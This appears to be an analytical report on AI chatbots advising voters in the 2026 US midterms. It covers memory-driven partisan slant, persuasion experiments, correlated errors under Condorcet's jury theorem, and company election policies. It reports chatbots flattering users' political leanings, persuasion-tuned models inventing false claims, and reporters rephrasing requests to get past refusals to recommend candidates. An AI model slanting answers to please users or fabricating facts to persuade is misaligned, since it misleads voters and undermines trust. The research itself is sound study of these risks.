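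When a race gets as little coverage as our Texan's for the State Board of Education, a few well-written pages could supply most of a chatbot's answer. Voters benefit when a chatbot can find accurate information about a neglected candidate. But the techniques that help it do so also work for exaggerated or made-up claims, and a chatbot that mistakes a party newspaper for journalism can't warn readers about them.

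### Answers that lean towards the user

What users say about themselves can also change a model's answers. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions (573 questions, each in 22 variations) almost every day for about four months. Fortune (2025) reports that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed the answers to varying degrees.

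A chatbot may have enough information to guess a user's party even if the user hasn't stated it. To test this, the Princeton researchers compared answers with memory on and off in their pre-election audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

The researchers asked twice in each setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, and they needed to know by how much. According to Princeton CITP, an answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers from the same setting did. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings normally spread, and 0.12 of one was roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

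With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a shift too small for most users to notice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory would favour the user's side more than a random answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least one point further away in 14%.

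Some shifts were larger than the average. Democrats' answers moved most when they asked for voting advice, by 0.24 standard deviations, and Republicans' moved most on local election news, by 0.31. The overall shift for Republicans was too small to distinguish from chance. The average is more reliable than these subgroup results, which are more likely to be flukes, but the researchers call the whole analysis preliminary.

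With memory on, ChatGPT's sources leaned no further left or right and it described the candidates no more warmly or coldly, but its emphasis changed. Answers to Democrats listed the Republican candidate first 56% of the time without memory and 48% with it. This count doesn't depend on the AI judges, so it is a useful check on them. Any political bias in the judges also matters less here than in most studies, because a judge that always rated answers as too Republican would do so whether memory was on or off.

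Not all personalisation is slant. If ChatGPT remembers that our Texan rents her home, it should probably mention the candidates' housing plans. But the largest differences appeared in answers about local election news, such as what happened at a rally in Port Huron. Personalisation is harder to defend there than in advice about whom to choose, because a Democrat and a Republican asking about the rally need the same facts.

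Users can also add slant by asking leading questions. David Rand told The New York Times that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates the way the voter already sees them. Turning off the AI's memory won't prevent this if the question itself assumes a conclusion.

### Could an advisor be neutral?

Brookings, an American research institute, tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and concluded that the way developers train these models makes some political bias unavoidable. Training text contains some opinions more often than others, and the people who rate a model's answers have opinions too. Better training wouldn't fully solve the problem, because any useful answer leaves things out. Somebody or something must decide which issues to cover, how much space each candidate gets, and whose name comes first.

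No rule for those decisions is neutral between all candidates. Suppose a race has two major candidates and one with 2% support. Giving all three equal space favours the minor candidate, while giving space in proportion to support favours the two who are already ahead. If one candidate has made far more false claims, correcting every claim looks partisan, while correcting the same number for each candidate makes them seem equally honest. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because it leaves the voter with whatever she already believed or saw in an advertisement.

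Cen and colleagues note a trade-off between following a user's directions and staying neutral about the election. An advisor needs to consider the voter's views to recommend a suitable candidate, but if it follows them closely, it may only repeat them.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some advisors can still be less slanted than others. A judge who has opinions can still apply the same rule to both sides. Developers can state a baseline, measure how far their model departs from it and reduce the gap. Michel Schimpf, who helped build the German election chatbot Wahl.Chat, takes this approach. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that unbiased information doesn't exist. Wahl.Chat relied on party manifestos and attributed each statement to the party that made it, so voters could see whose view they were reading.

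AI companies usually measure even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats comparable requests from opposing sides alike. Anthropic has said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Its test uses pairs of matching requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A grading model checks whether Claude made the same effort on both, acknowledged the other side's arguments, and refused either request. OpenAI's test looks for five faults: giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, encouraging a user's slanted language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

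These tests would catch a chatbot that writes a lively essay for one party and a reluctant one for the other, but not necessarily the faults found in the German, Dutch and Japanese studies. A model can write equally good essays for every party and still recommend the wrong one to a voter, because the tests don't include matching voters with parties. It can also pass with search off, then use mostly partisan pages when search is on. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, but most of those replies had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often voters would get biased advice.

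Tests of single replies also miss what happens over a long conversation. Vetto, an AI evaluation company, had a model play the user in conversations of 26 to 30 messages across 54 scenarios, and four other models judged whether the chatbot had stayed neutral. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. A central problem was that the chatbots gave way to the user's political direction.

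The ranking may be unreliable, because AI judges may share the biases they are meant to detect and a simulated user may push harder than a real one. A Grok model came first, which is surprising because a later version recommended Republicans in 92% of Convovo's answers. But resisting pressure from a user is a different ability from choosing between candidates without any information about the user.

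### When a chatbot tries to persuade

Several large experiments have tested how far chatbots can sway people, but most used chatbots instructed to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the run-up to the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

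In the American experiment, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts among opposing voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Opinions of Trump and Harris were probably firmer, since voters had been hearing about both for years. The effects were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements.

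Changes in warmth towards a candidate don't always change a vote. Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that one in 21 people who talked to the Harris chatbot changed whom they planned to vote for, as did one in 35 who talked to the Trump chatbot. These are stated intentions, and the conversations lasted only a few rounds. Lin and colleagues surveyed people again more than a month later and found that roughly a third of the effect remained.

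The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving facts and evidence on policy, and some of those facts were wrong. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. Voters therefore can't judge whether a claim is accurate by how convincing it feels.

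*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in Science, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. Over a third of a conversation's effect lasted at least a month, similar to what Lin and colleagues found.

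The most effective instruction was to provide as much information as possible. But the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) describes the same trade-off. This is probably because a model that must keep producing supporting claims soon runs out of true ones. Training a chatbot only to win arguments therefore tends to produce one that makes things up, even if nobody asks it to lie.

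*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on whether AI is more persuasive than humans. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group talked to ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much more each type of human persuader changed people's ratings than the unrelated chat did, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

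| Human persuader | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 or 14 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, had around eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. Before the second experiment, 43 of them studied the AI's methods, practised against it and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance. No individual human was clearly better than the AI.

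The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. This supports the explanation that the AI wins by supplying more information. It also limits how far the result applies to face-to-face politics, where nobody can deliver information that quickly.

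In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a screen, though giving to a popular charity is easier than voting for a party one dislikes.

### When nobody has told it to persuade

An advisor should be less influential than these chatbots, which use every reply to support one side. Most advisors give arguments for several sides, so any slant is mixed with information that points the other way. The voter can also change the subject or ask for the opposing case, which the advisor will usually provide. If a chatbot that argues as hard as it can changes 3% to 5% of votes, a shift of a tenth of a point on Princeton's scale should change far fewer.

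But the same slant might have more influence when it comes from a source that seems neutral. The people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and could be on their guard, whereas a voter who consults an advisor has asked for its help. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of suspecting bias by having ChatGPT argue against people's misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT changed fewer minds among people who had been given reason to think it was politically biased.

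Advisors also quickly write long answers full of facts, the kind that worked best in the persuasion experiments. They don't need to know much about the user to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If so, the slant in an advisor's facts matters more than its ability to tailor them to a particular voter.

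The best test would give people an advisor with a hidden slant and let them use it normally. Fisher and colleagues came close to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They gave some participants a chatbot with a liberal or conservative slant and others a neutral one, then asked them to form opinions on political topics and divide a city's budget. Participants with a slanted chatbot moved towards its side, even when it opposed their own party.

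Models that haven't been instructed to persuade anyone may also have some influence on voters. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024), cited by Princeton CITP, 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with such models, and the Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Those figures compare the same people before and after the conversation, so some of the change may have come from thinking harder about the race.

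In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, telling GPT-4o to argue for one side made no difference to its effect on people's beliefs. This may be because participants researched immigration, climate change and other subjects they had heard about for years, while Fisher and colleagues chose topics that most people knew little about. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more).

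If that explanation is right, slanted advice should have little effect on a voter choosing between two famous Senate candidates and a much larger effect on a voter choosing a member of the State Board of Education. The second voter has fewer existing opinions that might conflict with the advice, and there are fewer sources that could correct her chatbot. None of these experiments gave people a secretly slanted advisor for a real local race and then checked how they voted.

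## What happens when many voters consult the same few systems?

An election adds up millions of choices, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If our Texan picks the wrong candidate for land commissioner and her neighbour makes the opposite mistake, the result is the same as if both had chosen well. But if both asked the same chatbot and it misread the same web page, their mistakes push the result in the same direction. Correlated errors from a shared source can make an electorate less reliable, even if the source is more accurate than the voters who consult it.

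### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, and that this chance is better than half (competence). It also assumes that one voter's chance of being right is the same whether or not another voter is right (independence). If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as voters are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth.

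If 1,001 voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. On average, about 551 of them vote correctly, which is 50 more than the 501 needed for a majority. Chance typically moves that total by about 16 votes, so it very rarely drops below 501.

Now suppose 200 of them follow one advisor that is right 80% of the time. Average individual accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. But when the advisor is wrong, all 200 are wrong, and the other 801 supply only about 441 correct votes, far short of the 501 needed for a majority. The majority is therefore right only when the advisor is, and the risk of a wrong result rises from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5.

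It takes far fewer than 200 followers to do damage. Let s be the share of voters who follow the advisor and p the accuracy of everyone else. When the advisor is wrong, all the correct votes come from the people who ignored it, so the majority is still right only if:

(1 − s) × p > 1/2, which means s < 1 − 1/(2p)

With p at 0.55, the limit is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) expresses this limit as Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is how much likelier voters are to choose the right option than the wrong one (here 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10). The advisor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because the formula describes the elections that the advisor gets wrong. The limit rises steeply with the voters' accuracy, from about 2% if they are right 51% of the time to about 17% if they are right 60% of the time.

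| Voters who follow the advisor | Average individual accuracy | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 99% |
| 91 | 57% | 90% |
| 200 | 60% | 80% |
| All 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

The decline is gradual here because the electorate has only 1,001 voters. With millions of voters, nearly all of the decline would occur around 9%.

This dependence would be almost impossible to notice by comparing individual ballots. Karge shows that if the advisor is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes equals s². At the tipping share, the correlation is less than 0.01, where 1 means that the two always vote alike.

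### Where the model fails

Real voters are not independent now. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people still share evidence and ways of interpreting it. They also share parties, newspapers and endorsements. Many of the Texan Republicans who chose Paxton in the runoff may have been following Donald Trump's recommendation, and there were surely enough of them to pass any 9% threshold. No real electorate is right 99.9% of the time, so the drop to 80% exaggerates the effect AI advisors would have.

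Whether AI advisors make voters' mistakes more correlated depends on what they replace. Mistakes become more correlated if the readers of 20 local newspapers all switch to one chatbot, but less correlated if people who used to copy one famous politician's endorsements switch to several different chatbots.

The competence assumption is also doubtful for small races. If our 1,001 voters know nothing about the candidates for the State Board of Education, each is right 50% of the time, and so is the majority. If 200 of them follow the advisor that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right about 80% of the time. The advisor that made the result worse among slightly informed voters therefore makes it much better among voters who are guessing. This supports Alexander's case for using AI on obscure offices, provided the advisor is right that often, which is hardest to achieve when little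 has been written about the candidates.

It also matters whether people follow the advisor or learn from it. Suppose the 200 use it only to study the candidates, then make up their own minds and are right 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each of them improves much less than they would by following it, but the majority is now right more than 99.99% of the time. In practice, people who learn from one source will share some of its factual mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. The encyclopedia describes a similar trade-off when voters discuss an issue beforehand, which makes them less independent but usually more competent.

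The deeper problem is that the theorem needs one correct option, but voters want different things. A renter and a landlord can vote for opposing candidates and both be right about who would serve them better. In a version of the theorem that allows for this, each voter judges which option is best for her, and the majority tends to find the option that is best for most people. Here an advisor causes a shared error when it matches a whole type of voter with the wrong party, as Gemini did when it matched Germans whose views fitted the CDU/CSU with the AfD.

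We can also leave correctness out and simply count votes. Imagine a race between two candidates with a million voters, a fifth of whom consult the same system. If it moves 3% of those 200,000 people from one candidate to the other, 6,000 votes change hands. One candidate loses 6,000 and the other gains 6,000, so the margin shifts by 12,000 votes, or 1.2 percentage points:

0.20 × 0.03 × 2 = 0.012

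That would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5%. But both inputs are high for 2026. Even chatbots told to argue for a candidate changed only about 3% to 5% of voting intentions. If only the 8% of adults in Pew's survey had consulted a chatbot, the same 3% would have moved the margin by about half a point. The 3% is also a net figure, so an advisor that moved equal numbers of voters in each direction would not change the margin.

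A half-point shift in the vote would decide few races, but a national chatbot with a consistent slant could push every close race toward the same party, which could matter in a closely divided legislature. When ten local newspapers misjudge ten local races, their mistakes will probably help different parties.

### Where the idea of monoculture comes from

The theory of what happens when many people rely on one algorithm began with hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or buy a more accurate ranking that its competitor can also buy. They proved that both firms may sensibly choose the shared ranking even though both would do better, on average, if each used its own.

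This happens because the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the same list, whose mistakes have already shaped the first firm's choice. With its own ranking, it would get a fresh assessment of the remaining applicants. People had previously compared algorithmic monoculture to a field planted with one crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the harm can occur without any such shock.

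Elections differ from hiring because any number of voters can choose the same candidate, while two firms can't hire the same person. In both, though, an algorithm can be the best choice for each user and still make the combined outcome worse. The harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That is less reassuring for elections, because a firm that hires badly bears most of the harm itself, while a majority's wrong choice binds everyone.

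Systems from different companies can also form a monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the concern to nominally separate systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. If the systems share enough, the same people may fare badly with all of them.

### How alike are the systems?

The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when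 they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, AI advisors' mistakes will become less independent as the advisors improve.

Most of these were general knowledge questions, so they provide little direct evidence about candidates. In a two-person race, two wrong advisors always name the same person, so the important measure is how often they are wrong at the same time. The team's hiring simulation comes closer to measuring this. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, and around 20% of applicants were rejected by all twenty firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and at random. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the agreement was error, but a minor candidate could face something similar if every chatbot overlooks her.

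Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

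That study has since met serious criticism. Jiang and colleagues used the scores of answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and those are bound to be low. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Still, pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. The critics also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

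Their main complaint is that the original study didn't measure how similar people's answers would be. Other researchers have measured this for creative tasks, and Kim and colleagues quote their finding that LLMs' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. I think the critics are right that the evidence for a "hivemind" is weaker than it first looked, but the models do seem less varied than a crowd of people.

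For voting advice, similar opinions matter more than similar metaphors. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that when LLMs answer as members of a social group, they overestimate how common the group's main opinion is and sometimes leave out minority views. If our Texan tells a chatbot only that she rents her home, its advice may therefore reflect the typical renter's politics. If this happens to every renter who writes a short prompt, renters who disagree about taxes and schools will get much the same recommendation.

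Using these systems may also narrow what people write and think. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites research in which writing with an LLM made the linguistic and cultural patterns in people's language more uniform. A review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), argues that giving millions of people the same suggestions gives them a shared starting point, and that people may adopt a model's framing of an issue without noticing. Most of this work is about writing and expression. It makes a similar effect on political opinions plausible, but it can't show that voters' opinions have become more alike.

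### Personal answers and rival systems

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six rival models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a comparison group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The study found no clear differences between the six models' effects on what people believed, but it had only about 43 people for each combination of model and topic, so it could have missed moderate differences.

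People's opinions did not become more alike. Their spread grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though the difference from the comparison group could have been chance. In earlier studies, when groups of citizens discussed the same proposals with one another, their opinions moved closer together. The researchers suggest that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, but did not confirm this.

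Personal advice may therefore split voters instead of uniting them. ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when its memory was on. An advisor that nudged Democrats and Republicans equally far in opposite directions would hardly change the margin, but voters who already had a wrong idea about a candidate would hold it more firmly.

But personalized advice can still move many voters in the same direction. The models in the Japanese study responded to each voter's stated position, yet recommended the Communist Party to many left-wing voters. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, average opinion shifted even though people remained as divided as before. Advice changes an election margin if it moves more people one way than the other, which can happen even when opinions remain widely spread.

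Pushing many voters in the same direction is not always a mistake, either. The average shifts in this experiment tended to go in the same direction as those in the citizens' group discussions, where people had balanced briefings and could question experts. The models may therefore have moved people partly by telling them things that most would find persuasive on reflection.

Another objection is that rival systems disagree. Grok and GPT, for example, picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. How developers combine LLMs can matter too. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that, in simulations of people's opinions, different ways of having LLMs interact covered largely separate ranges of opinion. Both findings suggest that AI systems don't share a single view of politics. But opposite slants cancel out only if similar numbers of persuadable voters use each system. Suppose 12% of voters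 use a system that moves 3% of them towards the Democrats, and 8% use another that moves 3% of them towards the Republicans. The margin still shifts by about a quarter of a point, though that is much less than the 1.2 points it would shift if both systems moved voters the same way.

Systems from rival companies can also share factual errors, as Gemini and Copilot did when both repeated the unfounded allegation against Talarico.

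### How candidates might adapt

Candidates change their positions, enter or leave races and form coalitions in response to electoral incentives, as Flanigan and Volić note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026). If enough voters take advice from a few systems, candidates have an incentive to do whatever earns them favorable advice from those systems.

The classic theory predicts that candidates will move towards the middle. It assumes that voters sit along one left-right line and prefer whoever is closest. The option preferred by the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side, then beats any other in a two-way contest. Accurate advisors should strengthen this tendency, since more voters would notice when a candidate moved closer to them.

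It could also go the other way, depending on the rule the advisor uses. Imagine a Republican candidate in Texas who breaks with his party over school vouchers. If an advisor compares candidates issue by issue, he may win over some Democrats. If it infers that a "liberal" wants a Democrat without comparing the candidates' positions, as Claude did with Alexander, the candidate gains nothing by moderating and may lose support in his own party. If it favours whoever takes the strongest position on the voter's side, he would do better to become more extreme. Because nobody can inspect a chatbot's rule, campaigns would have to discover it by trial and error, and well-funded campaigns can run more trials.

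Candidates may also concentrate on the issues that advisors cover. A candidate who expects voters to compare positions on healthcare and crime will publish careful positions on both, and has less reason to discuss the leasing of state land. Careful positions would be an improvement on slogans, but the advisor, and whoever writes the pages it draws on, would have much of the power to decide what the election is about.

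IBTimes UK reports that in Convovo's test, Grok cited X in 41% of its answers. It also cited VoteSmart, which collects candidates' positions, and OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. OpenAI's model often cited the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, all of which have content partnerships with OpenAI. A campaign may therefore need quite different outlets to reach each system's users. Groups that publish voter guides would also gain influence, because a candidate who used to ignore their questionnaires might now answer them to reach a chatbot's users. If a group has strong views, its questions will pull candidates towards those views.

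If every campaign also drafts its answers with the same few models, the candidates could start to sound alike, which would make them harder to compare honestly. So far, there is evidence that campaigns are adapting their websites and publicity, but changes to their policies are still only a prediction.

### What several advisors would cure

Having several advisors helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. In the example of 1,001 voters, suppose the 200 followers split evenly between two advisors that are each right 80% of the time. If the advisors' errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of elections. When they disagree, their followers' votes cancel out and the other 801 voters almost always get it right. Overall, the majority is right about 96% of the time, compared with 80% when all 200 followed one advisor. If the two advisors share enough training data and sources to be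 wrong together in 12% of elections, the figure falls to 88%. If they are the same model under two brand names, it is 80% again.

A voter can also ask several advisors herself, as David Rand recommends. If she asks three independent advisors that are each right 80% of the time, they will all agree in about half of races and be right in 98% of those. Three copies of one model would always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. She can't tell from the answers whether her advisors are independent, so agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems.

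Disagreement is easy to misread too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisors that are each right 90% of the time. Their majority would be right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisors would dissent in 61% of cases. A user who took that dissent as a sign that the advisors were unreliable would reject advice that is almost always right. A narrow split does deserve caution. With 14 advisors that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 85% when they divide 8 to 6.

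More advisors can't make up for poor evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors who have all heard the same testimony are not independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. Extra jurors can correct one another's reasoning, but misleading testimony can mislead all of them. AI advisors that read the same web pages are in the same position. They may catch one another's mistakes in summarising a candidate's record, but none of them can report a vote that nobody wrote about. In the State Board of Education race, our Texan might benefit more from having another reporter at the board's meetings than from consulting four more chatbots.

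## What rules and designs could make the advice trustworthy?

The simplest rule would bar chatbots from telling anyone whom to vote for. Abdiaziz Ahmed, who works on technology policy at the Brennan Center, told NPR that chatbots should explain candidates' positions accurately and evenly and show their sources, but shouldn't recommend anyone. He also warned that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may just reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

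There are good arguments for Ahmed's position. A recommendation reduces several uncertain steps (the search, the summary, the guess about the voter's priorities) to one name. A voter who gets facts and links has some chance of noticing a mistake in one of those steps. People who use a chatbot only to learn are also less likely to all make the same mistake than people who copy its pick.

Alexander and Velez would answer that a refusal sends hurried voters back to worse shortcuts. Data from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) strengthen this objection. Claude's users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Party labels are often missing from these races and measures, so voters lose the most when a chatbot refuses, but its advice is also least reliable there.

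Another objection is that AI advisors already steer people by choosing which facts to present. Grok and GPT looked up different issues, which suggests that this happens. A ban on recommendations would leave this influence in place and might make it harder to see, because voters can tell which way a system leans when it names a candidate.

The rule is also hard to enforce. NPR's reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative in New York, and all five chatbots they tested at first declined to recommend anyone. The reporters then wrote that they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. Claude gave one name per race. ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI also gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, and only Gemini still refused. Researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call these "leaky refusals". But asking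 which candidates are furthest left on abortion is close to a factual question, and campaign groups answer it every year with scorecards. A strict ban would have to cover that question too, or voters could get around the ban by rephrasing their requests.

A better dividing line is whether the voter has given the system any criteria to apply. If she hasn't, a recommendation can only come from the model's own preferences, so the system should decline to make one. If she has, it can show her which candidate is closest on each criterion, where it found no evidence, and which priorities would change the result if she ranked them differently. ChatGPT did something like this for Adam Johnson in West Virginia. Ahmed could still object that the voter can't tell whether the match is right, so the sources matter as much as the rule.

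### What the companies promised

Three of the main chatbot makers published election policies for 2026: OpenAI in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Anthropic in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and Google in Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026). None of these documents has a rule against naming a candidate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
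|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote | Democracy Works data inside ChatGPT, with links to official sites | A banner linking to Democracy Works' TurboVote site | Official and Democracy Works data in Search's AI features and Gemini |
| Political balance | Objective by default, with the user in control | Equal depth and rigour for different viewpoints | Not mentioned |
| Recommending a candidate | Not mentioned, but people should make their own decisions | Not mentioned, but answers should help people reach their own conclusions | Not mentioned |

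Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to put Democracy Works' state-specific information directly into Claude's answers later in October. OpenAI also banned political advertising on ChatGPT for this election cycle and prohibits campaigns from using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. NPR found no election policy from Microsoft or from SpaceX, which makes Grok, and Meta's policy doesn't mention its chatbot.

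The gap in the last row of the table is a weakness. OpenAI's 2026 page doesn't repeat its 2024 statement that ChatGPT had instructions not to recommend candidates. Princeton's researchers saw a change in ChatGPT's answers, which may have happened because a rule lapsed on election day. If so, OpenAI could publish the rule and its dates so that outsiders could check whether ChatGPT follows it.

AI companies have moved away from blanket refusals to discuss elections. In 2024, Google restricted election answers in Gemini and in the AI summaries above its search results. Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that by June 2026 Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered election questions, though ordinary Google searches still omitted the AI summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic count some refusals as faults in their bias tests. Bernard doubts that refusing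 is a sign of bias, and a model that refuses everyone equally is indeed unhelpful rather than slanted.

Anthropic publishes the most test results, but they measure less than a voter might assume. Its April models searched the web in response to 92% and 95% of more than 600 election prompts, but searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The same models scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. Fortune (2025) reports that in an earlier round of that test, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. A later Grok model made lopsided picks in Convovo's test, which suggests that a high even-handedness score doesn't guarantee even-handed recommendations.

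Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) also suggests that requests for a recommendation are rare. It puts them at about 0.01% of US conversations, or only about 25 of the 250,000 sampled in one week of September. Election questions of all kinds made up 0.51%, so users asked for a recommendation in roughly one election conversation in 50. In the Yale study, by contrast, 36% of people asked for one. But Anthropic counted conversations while Yale counted people, and a person who asks ten factual questions may ask for a recommendation only once. September was also early in the election season. On election day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share.

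### Where the facts come from

The usual design lets the model search the open web, so it can answer questions about a campaign that began after its training ended. It is also the only design that can find last week's debate or a local paper's interview with a judge. But anyone can write the pages it searches. The States United Democracy Center examined 3,481 links that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave in early 2026, and 12.3% led to Wikipedia. ChatGPT's answers about candidates for governor averaged more than five Wikipedia links, and the two systems almost never linked to a state election site when asked who was running. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots shifted to less trustworthy sources when asked about attacks on a candidate, according to NPR.

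A curated database restricts what the system can read. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that the organization collects data on polling places, early voting sites and drop-off locations from state and local officials. Such a database addresses the most damaging factual errors, those about how and when to vote. Princeton's researchers showed that ChatGPT cited Democracy Works heavily before the midterms, but they didn't test whether this made the answers more accurate. A banner such as Anthropic's is a cruder remedy, but it sits outside the generated text, so it still sends voters to the right place when the answer above it is wrong.

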